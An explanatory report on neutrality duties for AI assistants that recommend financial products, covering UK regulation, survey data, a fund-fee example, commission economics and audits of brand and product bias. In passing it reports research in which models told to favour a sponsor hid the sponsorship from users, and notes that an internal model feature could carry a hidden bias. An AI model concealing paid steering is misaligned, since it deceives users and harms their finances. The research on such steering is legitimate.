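# Duties of neutrality for AI assistants that recommend financial products

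## What neutrality means when an assistant recommends a financial product

A general-purpose assistant is a chatbot or software agent, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, that answers questions on any subject. People use the same assistant to plan a meal, draft a letter and pick a pension fund, and developers do not sell these assistants as financial services. A financial product recommendation is an answer that points someone towards a particular fund, loan, card, account or insurance policy, or towards one provider over another.

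Most people would want an assistant's recommendation of a financial product to be neutral, but neutrality covers several demands, and an assistant can meet one while failing another. A chatbot cannot owe duties, so any duty of neutrality falls on the company that builds and runs it. Here, "the assistant's duty" means that company's duty.

### Information, comparison and recommendation

General information explains how something works, such as why fees matter or what an index fund is (a fund that holds the shares in a published list, so that its return follows the list). A ranked comparison orders products by some measure, such as the yearly charge. A personal recommendation is advice on what one person should do, given their age, savings, debts and willingness to take risks.

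UK law treats personal recommendations differently from other help with financial products. Mills (2026), *AI and the future of retail financial services*, a review for the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), describes regulated advice as a personal recommendation based on individual circumstances. To give it, a firm needs authorisation from the FCA, which supervises the conduct of UK financial firms. Guidance means giving information or narrowing the options without making a personal recommendation. Targeted support is a newer category between the two, in which authorised firms make suggestions about pensions and investments to groups of customers with common characteristics. The line between activities that need authorisation and those that do not is called the regulatory perimeter.

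A conversation with an assistant can move between these categories in a couple of minutes. Someone asks what an index fund is, then which ones are cheapest, then mentions that the money is for retirement in 20 years, then asks which to buy. Nothing marks the point where information became advice. Mills calls the result "advice-like support", meaning highly personalised help that falls outside the regulatory perimeter but would count as regulated advice inside it.

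Yonder's *AI Consumer Research*, which the FCA commissioned for the Mills review in April 2026, surveyed 5,026 UK bank customers online, including 630 who had used AI while shopping for a financial product. Of those 630, 72% had used it to summarise or explain information, and 58% had asked it to suggest what they should do based on details they supplied. One in five had uploaded personal documents such as bank statements.

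Simpler answers can also be biased. An explanation of index funds that leaves out fees favors the expensive ones, and a ranking depends on who chose the measure.

### How many people ask, and what they believe

Estimates of use vary widely, partly because the questions differ. OpenAI reported in May 2026 that more than 200 million people a month use ChatGPT for help with budgeting, investment questions and similar matters. *Nearly half of global consumers now use AI to guide savings* (2026), a survey by the consultancy EY of more than 18,000 people in 23 countries, found that 49% had used AI to support savings and investment decisions in the past six months. For the UK, Mills estimates that 16% of adults, or about 9 million people, ask general-purpose apps financial questions.

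People who already invest use AI assistants more. In Opinium's *AI and Investing*, a June 2026 survey, 54% of 836 UK retail investors had used AI for information about investing, and 43% would use it when choosing where to put their money. Professional Paraplanner's *One in four retail investors turn to AI to support financial decisions* (2026) reported the same month that research by Fidelity International, an asset manager, found that only 23% of investors use AI to help inform their investment decisions, which is a narrower measure than ever having looked something up.

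AI use is also concentrated in areas where people have traditionally wanted an expert. Yonder found that 34% of people who had shopped for investments in the past year used AI to help, compared with 8% of those shopping for car insurance. (The figure for debt advice was 45%, but only about 100 respondents had sought any.) Across the six products Yonder asked about, 14% to 25% simply followed the AI's suggestion, while 62% to 80% compared it with other sources. Comparing sources limits the harm a bad recommendation can do, but an assistant that decides which three funds a person compares has already done much of the choosing.

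Surveys show that people are divided on whether to trust AI for financial guidance. In the Yonder survey, 26% called tools like ChatGPT a reliable source of financial information or advice and 36% called them unreliable, but 57% of those who had used AI for their finances called them reliable. Investors surveyed by Opinium split 45% to 49% on whether they trust chatbots for investment guidance. Only about 9% of UK adults take traditional regulated advice in a year, according to the FCA's 2024 Financial Lives survey, so for many people the alternative to asking a chatbot is getting no advice from anyone licensed.

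The Mills review's headline finding, that one in five UK adults is open to AI making decisions for them, should be read with care. Yonder showed each respondent a description of an imaginary service at three levels of independence. At the highest level, the AI switches products or moves money by itself, within rules the customer has set. Only 4% said they would definitely use this version and another 16% said they probably would, while 68% said they would not. At the lowest level, which is closest to what assistants already do, the AI reviews a person's accounts and makes recommendations, and 36% said they would use it.

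Many people don't know what protection they have if an AI assistant's financial advice turns out badly. Only 40% of Yonder's respondents knew that they would have no formal route to redress after following a general-purpose assistant's investment advice. Among those who use AI for personal finance, 41% believed in at least one protection that does not exist, compared with 21% of all respondents. The FCA's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities* reports that 44% of 666 people aged 18 to 40 who invest or are thinking of it wrongly thought that a regulator covers AI-generated financial information. The press has also reported a figure of 40%, as in Grice (2026), *FCA sounds the alarm on rise of unregulated AI financial advice*. People who think the advice is regulated have less reason to ask who is paying for the recommendation.

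In the Yonder survey, 63% were highly concerned that AI would recommend products or actions that benefit companies rather than themselves, and only 21% of AI users expected it to give them more unbiased information.

### A running case: two funds, one index

Suppose a user has $10,000 to invest for 20 years and asks an assistant to choose between two funds. Both track the same index. One charges 0.05% a year and the other 0.75%. Assume that the index grows by 6% a year before fees. Subtracting the fee leaves growth of 5.95% in the cheaper fund and 5.25% in the dearer one, so after 20 years:

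- cheaper fund: $10,000 × 1.0595²⁰ = $31,770
- dearer fund: $10,000 × 1.0525²⁰ = $27,825
- difference: $3,945

The dearer fund costs the user about $3,900, more than a third of the original sum. The gap opens slowly:

| After | Fund charging 0.05% | Fund charging 0.75% | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $10,595 | $10,525 | $70 |
| 10 years | $17,824 | $16,681 | $1,143 |
| 20 years | $31,770 | $27,825 | $3,945 |

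Twenty payments of $70 would total only $1,400. The rest of the gap arises because the fee is a percentage of a growing balance, and because money paid in fees earns no further returns. Subtracting the fee from the growth rate is a simplification. If the fund instead deducts its fee as a percentage of the balance at the end of each year, the gap is about $4,160.

The 6% is a guess, but the ranking of the funds does not depend on it. Write *G* for the factor by which the index multiplies over the 20 years and *f* for the yearly fee. With the fee as a slice of the balance, the user ends up with

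$10,000 × *G* × (1 − *f*)²⁰

Both funds have the same *G*, so dividing one result by the other cancels it and leaves (0.9995 ÷ 0.9925)²⁰, or about 1.15. The cheaper fund finishes about 15% ahead whether the index triples or halves.

In economists' terms, the cheaper fund dominates the more expensive one: for any given sum invested, it leaves the investor with more money in every possible market. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) reports an experiment in which participants chose between two providers of funds on a single virtual index, one of which dominated the other. The experiment used this design because it gives a right answer without any assumption about how much risk a person likes. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg note that real choices are messier, since dealing charges, platform costs and tax can sit outside a fund's headline fee. The running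 case assumes that those are equal. The question is deliberately easy, so that the user's unusual tastes cannot explain a wrong answer from an assistant.

### Three meanings of neutrality

*Equal treatment* means ranking and describing rival providers' products by the same criteria, including products from the assistant's maker and its partners. The opposite is self-preferencing, or ranking one's own product higher for reasons other than merit. Mills saw no sign of technology companies trying to make financial services a core business, so for now the temptation is mainly to favor partners' products.

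An assistant can also treat providers unequally when no money is involved. It may have a technical connection to only some providers, and in Mills's account, the comparison then looks broader than it is. A price comparison website can at least list the firms it covers, while a conversational answer may leave the user unaware of which providers were left out.

*Freedom from undisclosed payment* requires a company either to take no money for recommending products or to tell the user that it does, which is disclosure. Companies can earn from recommendations through advertising, partner apps and referral fees. A payment from a product provider to whoever recommends the product is an inducement, and if it moves the customer towards the product that pays more, the result is steering. Mills worries about the undisclosed case, where the consumer experiences "neutral assistance" while paid placement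 or some other commercial arrangement shapes the answer.

*Loyalty* means putting the user's interest ahead of the company's and anyone else's. A fiduciary is a person legally required to act with care and loyalty for another. Loyalty requires more than suitability, which means that a recommendation fits the customer's needs, finances and tolerance for risk. On a narrow reading of "fit", both funds in the running case are equally suitable for a 20-year saver, because they hold the same shares and carry the same market risk. A loyal adviser would still recommend the cheaper one.

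### Where the meanings conflict

A loyal adviser takes the client's side, so the adviser is not neutral in the everyday sense. A lawyer can be as fair-minded as a referee, but clients still want their lawyer to take their side. Four possible answers to the user with $10,000 show how much the meanings of neutrality differ.

| The assistant's answer | Equal treatment | Free from undisclosed payment | Loyal to the user |
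|---|---|---|---|
| Describes both funds at equal length and leaves the choice open | Yes | Yes | No |
| Recommends the dearer fund and tells the user that its provider pays for the placement | No | Yes | No |
| Recommends the dearer fund, unpaid, because it ranks all funds by how well known they are | Yes | Yes | No |
| Recommends the cheaper fund on fees, and hides a payment from its provider | Yes | No | Good result, but a hidden conflict |

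The evenly balanced answer would be the easiest for a company to defend, because no provider could complain about it. But it presents a choice with a right answer as a matter of taste, and picking the wrong fund costs the user about $3,900. Equal treatment does not strictly require a balanced answer, because applying one relevant criterion to both funds would put the cheaper one first. But it does allow a balanced answer, and it also allows an irrelevant criterion such as fame, as long as the criterion is the same for everyone.

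The hidden payment in the last row did no harm this time because the fund whose provider paid was also the better one. The user can't know that, and next time the provider of the more expensive fund may pay.

Strict rules about partners can also hurt users. If the cheaper fund belongs to a company with a commercial tie to the assistant's maker, a rule against putting partners first would push the better product down the list, and the user could pay more so that the assistant looks impartial. Equal treatment, as used here, allows a partner to come first on merit, but an outsider who sees a partner at the top of the list cannot easily tell whether it got there on merit or through favouritism.

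Loyalty is also difficult because it requires facts about the person. If the user already holds the more expensive fund and its provider charges an exit fee, then on the growth figures above, moving the $10,000 pays off only if the fee is below about $1,240. Above that, the loyal recommendation is to keep the current fund. A user who owes money on a credit card at 20% interest should probably buy neither fund until they have paid off the debt, but no even-handed comparison of funds would produce that answer. Mills lists the opposite behaviour, nudging a person towards a sale when they needed advice or other support, among the risks of commercial AI services. An assistant that adapts to such facts will rank the same two funds differently for different people, which can look much like favouritism to a provider or an auditor.

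## How payment can change a recommendation

Suppose the provider of the more expensive fund in the running case wants assistants to recommend it. A user who leaves $10,000 in that fund for 20 years pays roughly $2,550 in fees, against about $180 in the cheaper fund, so the seller of the worse product has far more to spend on winning the customer. It could use that money to influence the answer through the model's training, the sources the assistant draws on, the instructions the assistant's company gives it, a partner's app, an advertisement, a referral fee or a sale completed inside the chat. Users can see the advertisement but little of the rest.

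### Training and sources

Developers train a model on a very large body of text and then adjust it by rewarding some answers over others. A company that wanted to favour a partner could reward answers that recommend the partner's products. Bias can also arise unintentionally. If a company rewards answers that lead to clicks or purchases, and people click more readily on names they already know, the model will drift towards recommending heavily marketed products. Either way, the answer looks ordinary and carries no label, because the commercial influence entered during training, months before the user asked the question. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) commits the company to optimising answers for what is most helpful to the user, but nobody can check this from the chat window.

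Many assistants also search the web while composing an answer, and the sources they choose shape what they recommend. Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) note in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* that OpenAI and Google both have agreements giving them real-time access to data from the discussion site Reddit, and that OpenAI's partnership with the publisher Axel Springer lets ChatGPT use material from Politico and Business Insider. They also put 117 real shopping questions to ChatGPT and Gemini, three times each. For the same question, the two assistants had on average only 5.4% of their displayed websites in common, and in 76.7% of comparisons there was no overlap. The questions concerned physical products, and the study does not show that licensing deals caused the difference.

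AI companies pay licence fees to publishers, so the fees don't work like a commission, but a publisher's other income can still bias a recommendation. A website that earns money for each credit card its readers take out has a reason to praise the cards that pay it the most. An assistant that relies on the site's reviews can repeat that bias even if the assistant's maker earns nothing from the cards. The user sees links to some of the sources, but not the licensing agreement or the sites that the search left out.

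### Instructions the user does not see

The company that deploys a model also gives it written instructions, which users do not normally see. A bank that builds a chatbot on someone else's model can tell it to discuss only the bank's own accounts, and few customers would be surprised. The same instruction in a general-purpose assistant would be self-preferencing, and the answer might look just like an honest one. *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which models told to favour a sponsor concealed the sponsorship from users.

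OpenAI publishes its rules for such conflicts in the Model Spec, a description of how it wants its models to behave, which it revised on 29 October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. The five values are faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Honesty means being truthful about what the model knows, what it does and what it is uncertain about. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the new text with the old and finds this order of authority fundamentally unchanged.

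Under the Spec, a model should raise consequences that a person may have overlooked and then leave the decision to that person. In the running case, it would point out the difference in fees to someone about to buy the more expensive fund, and still let them buy it. This comes fairly close to loyalty. But a model can be honest only about the information it has been given. If the search system behind it ranks a partner first, or connects only to partners, the model may have no information showing that money played a part. It could follow every rule in the Spec and still give a steered answer, so the Spec cannot replace a rule about the company's own commercial systems.

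### Partner apps and the reach of a comparison

A partner app is another company's service running inside the assistant. Intuit, which owns the tax software TurboTax and the credit and loan comparison service Credit Karma, has the most developed financial link with ChatGPT. OpenAI (2025) announced a multi-year partnership with Intuit in November. Intuit's apps would help people find credit products, estimate tax refunds and book tax experts within the chat. The partnership included an agreement worth more than $100 million for Intuit to use OpenAI's models. Intuit has since reported that the TurboTax and Credit Karma apps are live.

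When an app opens, the user sees the partner's name but isn't told why this app opened instead of a rival's, and is unlikely to know that the partner is a large customer of the assistant's maker. The $100 million gives OpenAI a general reason to keep Intuit happy, though it is not a fee per recommendation and nothing in the announcement ties it to how often ChatGPT sends people to Credit Karma. Such an incentive is harder to detect than a commission and harder to write a rule against.

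Mills distinguishes three models for connecting assistants to financial providers: direct deals, private gateways and open standards. In a direct deal, the assistant's company negotiates a connection with each provider, so the assistant covers only those that have signed. A private gateway is a connection point that many providers share and one company controls. It can cover more firms, but its owner decides who joins and could charge for entry or for position. An open standard is a published technical specification that any provider can adopt. It has the lowest barrier to entry, but something must still determine which connected providers the assistant consults for a given question.

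Any of these can produce the narrow comparison that Mills warns about. Suppose 40 providers sell a fund that would suit the user, and the assistant can get live data from five of them. If the five were a random draw, the chance that they included the cheapest of the 40 would be 12.5%, and the chance that they included at least one of the cheapest four would be about 43%. They are unlikely to be a random draw, since a connection takes money and effort. The assistant can then truthfully report that it compared five funds and found the best of them, but the user never learns of the other 35. Mills expects whoever owns this layer to have influence over which products are visible and how they rank. The owner might be the maker of an operating system, a general-purpose app or a comparison service.

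Open standards do not keep payment out either. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common way for assistants to call outside services, or "servers". Pouryousef and colleagues took a census of public MCP servers in November 2026 and found evidence of advertising on only 579 of the 101,363 that responded with a list of their tools, or 0.57%. The operators of the servers had mostly inserted the advertisements themselves, without an advertising network. Of 6,499 advertisements, only 9.3% carried an explicit sponsored label, and 42.2% lacked all five of the elements the researchers looked for:

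- a sponsored label
- the advertiser's name
- the reason for showing the item
- the commercial relationship
- separation from unpaid results

An advertisement of this sort reaches the user only through the model's answer, so an unlabelled one can look like an ordinary search result. The tools also returned substantially different ads when the researchers kept the topic the same and changed only the user's intent, for instance by adding that they wanted to buy. The low overall rate of ads is reassuring, but another 159,724 servers in the census require credentials, and only their own users can see any ads on them. A bank's or insurer's connection to a customer's account would normally require credentials too.

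### Advertisements beside the answer

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026, for adults on the Free plan and the low-cost Go plan. The more expensive plans carry no ads. By 11 August it had launched ads in the UK, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026) announced the largest expansion, to 31 European countries including Germany, France, Spain and Italy. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that at the end of August the ad business was operating in more than 40 countries and earning at a rate of $1 billion a year.

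OpenAI has consistently promised that "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you". It also promises to label every ad as sponsored, to separate it visually from the answer, and to keep conversations private from advertisers, who receive only aggregate figures such as views and clicks. Its system picks an ad by matching advertisers' submissions to the topic of the conversation and, depending on settings, to past chats. Advertisers can also supply hints describing the conversations where they want to appear. Pouryousef and colleagues know of only one audit of advertisements in a deployed chatbot, which found that ChatGPT showed them below the response and apart from its text. This supports the promise about placement, but it doesn't show whether the text would have been the same without advertisers.

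In some proposed systems, advertisers bid while the model is writing and the winner's content goes into the text, so payment changes the words themselves. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses*, propose a strict separation. The model writes its whole answer first, and an auction then inserts ready-made, marked advertisements between its passages. The original sentences stay unchanged and in order, so deleting the ads would recover exactly the answer the model wrote. OpenAI's promise, taken at its word, amounts to the same guarantee, with the advertisement kept outside the answer altogether.

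Advertising can influence a user's decision even when it doesn't change the assistant's answer. ChatGPT might correctly recommend the cheaper fund and show, directly below, a labelled advertisement from a broker that sells the more expensive one. Advertising also creates a slower-acting incentive to give less definite answers. OpenAI reports that most campaigns now use bids per click or bids optimised for outcomes such as sales, and a user who has a firm answer has less reason to click. A company paid this way gains a little whenever its assistant describes two options even-handedly and leaves the choice open. Nothing suggests that OpenAI has acted on this incentive, but it exists even if advertising is kept out of the answers. OpenAI also plans to explore "more native" ways for businesses to interact with people in ChatGPT, and the more an advertisement resembles conversation, the harder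 it becomes to keep the two apart.

Financial products face stricter rules. OpenAI's *Ad policies*, last updated on 20 November 2026, allows financial advertising only from advertisers that OpenAI approves case by case. In the US, the eligible categories include bank accounts, credit cards, insurance, mortgages, personal loans and investing services. Elsewhere, OpenAI prohibits financial ads unless it has approved them, so the European launch did not by itself let sellers of funds and loans advertise in ChatGPT there. OpenAI also bans ads for debt settlement, credit repair and investments such as bullion, and allows no advertising in conversations about serious financial hardship.

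These are company rules, and the company can change them. In February OpenAI said that ads would not appear near "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics". Search Engine Journal reported that by August OpenAI was approving advertisers in finance, health care and legal services one at a time, though it still kept ads out of sensitive conversations.

Microsoft has shown ads in its chat assistant, now called Copilot, since 2023. In October 2024, Google began showing US users ads in AI Overviews, the generated summaries in its search results. The AI search company Perplexity began testing sponsored follow-up questions a month later. Anthropic instead promised in February 2026 to keep Claude free of advertising. That promise rules out the most visible way for payment to influence recommendations, but other rules would have to address less visible ways, such as partner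 connections and the choice of sources.

### Referral fees and purchases inside the chat

A referral fee is a payment for a customer who arrives or signs up because of a recommendation. It matters most where the assistant knows a person's finances and can take them through to an application. OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026) introduced such a feature in May, and US users on the Plus and Pro plans have had access since June. Once they link their accounts through Plaid, a service that connects apps to banks, ChatGPT can read their balances, transactions, investments and debts. It cannot move money or see full account numbers. OpenAI says the feature does not replace professional financial advice.

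OpenAI also said it wants to work with Intuit to let users get a credit card recommendation, see their odds of approval and apply, all inside ChatGPT. Intuit's Credit Karma is free to users and earns money from lenders and card issuers when people take up their offers. OpenAI did not state in the announcement whether it would receive a share, or anything else, when a user applied. Users would see the recommendation and the application form but would have to guess at the payments behind them. OpenAI's advertising rules require advertisers that pass customers on to another firm to disclose that role before collecting personal details, but that rule concerns who supplies the product and does not cover the size of the fee.

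Linked accounts sharpen the conflict because an assistant can use the same data equally well to help the user or to sell to them. An assistant that can see a credit card balance at 20% interest can tell the user to pay it off before buying any fund, but it can also identify a person who is about to need a loan. PPC Land, a trade publication, pointed out that OpenAI had not addressed whether data from linked accounts could influence advertising on the Free and Go plans. The question is hypothetical for now, since Plus and Pro carry no ads. But OpenAI says it aims to offer the finance feature to everyone, and its advertising system can already use context from a person's wider use of ChatGPT if their settings allow it.

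Buying inside the chat also removes a safeguard. Most people in Yonder's survey who asked AI about a financial product then compared its suggestion with other sources. Moving from a recommendation to a provider's website is a natural moment to do this, and that moment disappears when one conversation covers the suggestion, the approval odds and the application. The AI company also controls what is on offer. OpenAI's *Commerce policies*, which set the conditions for merchants in its shopping features, allow the company to remove any listing or restrict any merchant for any reason, so shoppers see only the listings that remain.

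### How a commission shifts advice

Economists use models to show how a payment affects a recommendation, even when the adviser cares about the customer. The best-known model is in Roman Inderst and Marco Ottaviani's *Competition through Commissions and Kickbacks* (2012). A simplified version has one customer, one adviser and two products.

Exactly one of the products, A or B, fits the customer. The adviser studies the customer's situation and concludes that A fits with probability *q*, so B fits with probability 1 − *q*. The adviser earns a commission of *f*_A for selling A and *f*_B for selling B. A good match is worth *w* to the adviser, whether from conscience, fear of a lawsuit or hope of repeat business. The adviser's expected gain is then

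- from recommending A: *f*_A + *wq*
- from recommending B: *f*_B + *w*(1 − *q*)

The adviser recommends A when the first amount is at least as large as the second. Rearranging gives

*q* ≥ 1/2 − (*f*_A − *f*_B) / (2*w*)

With equal commissions the threshold is 0.5, and the adviser recommends whichever product is more likely to fit. Suppose *w* is 100 and A pays the adviser 40 more than B. The threshold then falls by 40/200, from 0.5 to 0.3. When *q* is between 0.3 and 0.5, the adviser recommends A despite believing that B is more likely to fit.

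The number of people this affects depends on how *q* varies among customers. If it is uniform, meaning that every value between 0 and 1 is equally common, 20% of customers fall in the band from 0.3 to 0.5. The average *q* within the band is 0.4, so out of 100 customers the adviser steers 20, of whom 8 turn out to suit A anyway and 12 would have been better off with B. Steering therefore reduces the number of good matches from 75 in 100 to 71.

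| Extra commission on A (*w* = 100) | Threshold for recommending A | Customers steered from B to A | Customers who get the product that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0% | 75% |
| 20 | 0.4 | 10% | 74% |
| 40 | 0.3 | 20% | 71% |
| 80 | 0.1 | 40% | 59% |
| 100 | 0 | 50% | 50% |

The loss of good matches grows with the square of the commission gap. Doubling the gap from 40 to 80 doubles the number of people steered and quadruples the loss, from 4 matches in 100 to 16, because a small gap affects only people for whom the choices were almost equally good. At a gap of 100 the advice is worthless, since everyone gets the same recommendation.

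Only the largest payments change the advice in clear cases, so a test that uses only clear cases can miss steering. A customer with a *q* of 0.1 gets the right advice in every row of the table except the last two. (At a gap of 80, that customer is exactly on the threshold.) In the running case, the more expensive fund is never the better choice, so *q* is 0 and the adviser recommends that fund only if the extra commission is at least as large as *w*. An assistant could recommend the cheaper fund every time and still steer people choosing between two credit cards or two insurers, where the right answer is less obvious. If a payment did make it recommend the more expensive fund, that payment would be at least as large as its maker's whole stake in good advice.

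Inderst and Ottaviani argue that commissions can sometimes do more good than harm. A provider with lower costs can afford to pay a higher commission, which draws borderline customers towards it, and the savings can outweigh the harm from the extra mismatches. This is a serious argument against banning commissions outright, but it depends on where the money comes from. The more expensive fund can outbid its rival because it charges its investors more, so steering customers towards it has no such benefit to offset the harm.

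### Wary customers, reputation and software

So far the customer has followed the recommendation without question. A wary customer knows that the adviser earns more from A and adjusts for it. In the example, a wary customer who hears "buy A" can work out that *q* is between 0.3 and 1, so the chance that A fits is 65%. One who hears "buy B" can be 85% confident that B fits, because the adviser gave up money to recommend it. A naive customer assumes 75% in both cases. If a product that fits is worth $1,000 to the customer and one that doesn't is worth nothing, the naive customer will pay up to $750 for A and the wary one only $650.

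The wary customer still follows the advice, since 65% is better than even, and so ends up with the wrong product just as often. Wariness does change the price that A's provider can charge, and with it the provider's reason to pay large commissions. But to be wary in this way, a customer needs to know which of two recommended products pays more commission, or whether either pays any. Most of Yonder's respondents were suspicious of AI companies in general, which is not enough to work that out.

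Reputation affects recommendations through *w*, the adviser's loss from a bad match. If *w* doubles to 200, the same commission gap moves the threshold only to 0.4, and the adviser steers 10% of customers. This protection depends on customers finding out about bad matches. Customers will notice if a card issuer rejects them the day after an assistant told them to apply. Someone in the more expensive fund is $70 behind after a year, which ordinary market movements would hide, and may never learn that an otherwise identical fund cost less. Reputation therefore protects customers best against errors that show up quickly, whereas errors in pensions and long-term investments take decades to appear. OpenAI reported in March that advertising had had no impact on its measures of consumer trust, but this is only weak evidence about the quality of advice, because those measures cannot detect losses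 that customers haven't noticed.

A company whose adviser is software can prevent differences in commission from affecting its answers by keeping all information about payments from the model and from the people who train it. A human broker who knows what each product pays cannot forget it. By promising independent answers, OpenAI is in effect claiming to have withheld this information. A company that did not withhold it could shift recommendations toward products that pay it more for every user at once, and a customer who returned for a second opinion would be consulting the same adviser. It could also adjust the shift for each user, steering most strongly those whose questions suggest that they will not check.

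Software is also easier to test, at least in principle. An auditor could ask an assistant the same borderline question thousands of times, with and without a payment attached, and measure where the threshold lies. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that assistants often name different products when someone repeats a request, so a single answer shows little. They also found that the version of ChatGPT offered to software developers, the easiest to test in bulk, shared on average only 12% of its displayed websites with the consumer version. An outsider therefore has to test the consumer version, and only the company can switch the payments on and off to make the comparison.

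## What assistants recommend when nobody pays them

To find out whether payment has changed an assistant's recommendations, an auditor needs to know what the assistant recommends without it. Audits, which put controlled questions to a system and measure patterns in its answers, have found strong leanings towards particular products and providers even when nobody had paid for placement. A company that refuses all such payment can therefore still run an assistant that favours some sellers.

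### Audits of money questions

Zhi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation*, put 16,200 investment questions to seven language models, five times each. The questions varied in budget, time horizon, attitude to risk and market conditions, and most asked for specific stocks, mutual funds, cryptocurrencies or savings products. They measured how concentrated the answers were with the Gini index, which is 0 when every product gets an equal share and approaches 1 when a few products take nearly everything. It averaged about 0.94 across models and product types. GPT-4o included Microsoft in roughly 83% of its stock answers. Qwen-Plus, an Alibaba model, put 31.6% of the money it allocated to stocks into Apple. Gemini 1.5 Flash named only 12 different mutual funds in all its answers. Rewording the instructions in four ways, one of which told the model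 to treat each group fairly, lowered the index by only 0.02 on average.

These models date from 2024, so the exact figures are out of date. Concentrated recommendations also don't prove bias. In the running case, an assistant that always recommended the cheaper fund would be right every time. Some models in the audit favoured funds from Vanguard, an asset manager known for low fees, which may have been good advice. It is harder to see why Microsoft would suit almost everyone who wants a stock. Zhi and colleagues suspect that training data over-represents companies with heavy media coverage, though they did not test this.

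A favoured stock's later performance doesn't settle the matter either, because the model may have read about the outcome in training. *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (Kong, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 164 papers on language models in finance and found that only 26.8% acknowledged this problem.

One way to separate favouritism from merit is to change a product's name and leave its properties alone. Wu (2026), in *Auditing Asset-Specific Preferences in Financial Large Language Models*, did this with eight stores of money: cash, bank deposits, US Treasury bills, gold, Bitcoin, Ethereum, an S&P 500 index fund and housing. Nine models ranked them, ten times for each of eight purposes. Bitcoin's average position depended heavily on the purpose:

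| Purpose in the question | Bitcoin's average rank out of 8 | Share of answers with Bitcoin in the top 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve asset | 6.1 | 2% |
| Reliable money | 5.0 | 9% |
| Investment return | 3.0 | 77% |
| Crisis with limits on moving money | 1.5 | 97% |
| Money for an autonomous software agent | 1.2 | 100% |

Each instrument came with a short profile stating, for example, whether it was legal tender or had a fixed supply, and the models responded mostly to these stated properties. When Wu gave Bitcoin the Treasury bill's profile, its rank as reliable money improved by up to two places, depending on the model. Replacing the names with neutral labels never moved the average by more than one place. Bitstone, an invented currency with Bitcoin's profile, ranked about where Bitcoin did.

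Wu also found an internal feature of Gemma 3, an open Google model, that responds selectively to Bitcoin. Amplifying it raised Bitcoin's share of recommended portfolios by 5.2 percentage points, and suppressing it cut the share by 4.6 points. A developer could presumably build in a bias this way without leaving any trace in the assistant's written instructions.

In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) tested whether advice responds to the client. They invented 1,000 clients with varied ages, incomes, savings and time horizons, and had four OpenAI models build each a portfolio from the same 20 products. They then fitted a statistical model to find which facts about the client predicted the portfolio. For most of the models, the client's stated risk tolerance carried 57% to 88% of the predictive weight, and income counted for little. For GPT-5.4, the most capable of the four, the weight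 was spread more evenly. Ross and Lo point to similar reliance on stated risk tolerance in an audit by Fieberg and colleagues (2025), which according to Wu covered portfolio advice from 32 language models. An assistant that works this way treats all the available providers alike but may still miss the credit card debt that makes both funds in the running case a poor choice.

### Familiar names

Wu's instruments are types of asset, and most have no single seller. Company names seem to matter more. Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026), in *The Popular Get More Popular*, asked GPT, Gemini and Perplexity 80 shopping questions in Italian, 20 of them about insurance, such as which motorbike policy to choose. They repeated each question ten times with web search on and off, and with and without a description of the buyer, and collected 19,200 answers. They measured a brand's popularity by how often Italians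 search for its name on Google.

Brands in the most popular fifth appeared 1.4 to 2.8 times as often as the average brand. More popular brands were mentioned more often in 23 of the 24 combinations of assistant, sector and search setting, including all those for insurance. The exception was in travel. Web search made almost no difference, as a tenfold increase in a brand's popularity put it in 0.87 more answers per hundred without search and 0.89 more with it. Describing the buyer weakened the effect of popularity somewhat, by almost a fifth when the buyer wanted to spend as little as possible.

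Popular insurers may be popular because they are good, so Monaco and colleagues ran a second experiment. They gave four models five real product pages to rank and changed only the names on one of them. Under its true brand and product name, the page's average rank was 3.21. With invented names and otherwise identical text, it ranked lower, at 3.65. A little-known real brand also ranked above the invented one, but a famous brand did not rank significantly above a little-known one. The penalty therefore falls mainly on names that were not in the model's training data, such as a new insurer's.

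For financial products, some of that caution is reasonable. An insurer has to survive long enough to pay claims, and a firm that appears nowhere in a model's training data might be a fraud. But the sensible response is to look the firm up in the regulator's register, because marking it down without checking also penalises honest newcomers.

The exact products an assistant recommends vary between answers more than its favourite names do. *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (2026) tested three assistants on 207 questions. In at least half the topics, each assistant put its favourite name in its top five more than 80% of the time.

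The wording of a recommendation also affects how neutral it seems. The September 2026 shopping audit by Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues collected 1,536 responses from Google's AI Overviews and the consumer and developer versions of ChatGPT and Gemini. Among consumer answers that recommended a product, ChatGPT stated a first-person preference, such as "my pick", in 79%, compared with 7% for Gemini and 2% for AI Overviews. ChatGPT also called some product the best in 73% of these answers, compared with 43% for Gemini and 48% for AI Overviews. The audit covered only physical products, so it is an open question whether ChatGPT states preferences as readily about funds or loans. If it does, users get something much closer to a personal recommendation from ChatGPT than from its rivals, even when the evidence is the same.

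### Bias from the sources

An assistant can also pick up bias from other people's conflicts of interest. Stock analysts tend to be optimistic, partly because their employers may want business from the companies they cover. Hu and Zhao (2026), in *Fin-Bias*, collected 8,868 analyst reports, of which 72% were positive about the company and 0.3% negative. They asked language models for their own ratings, once with the full report of several thousand words and once without the opening sentence that gives the analyst's verdict. GPT-5 agreed with the analyst 87.4% of the time without that sentence and 94.6% with it. Even large models sometimes followed a false verdict that Hu and Zhao had planted. With the verdicts included, the models predicted returns about as badly as the analysts, choosing correctly among three categories about a third of the time.

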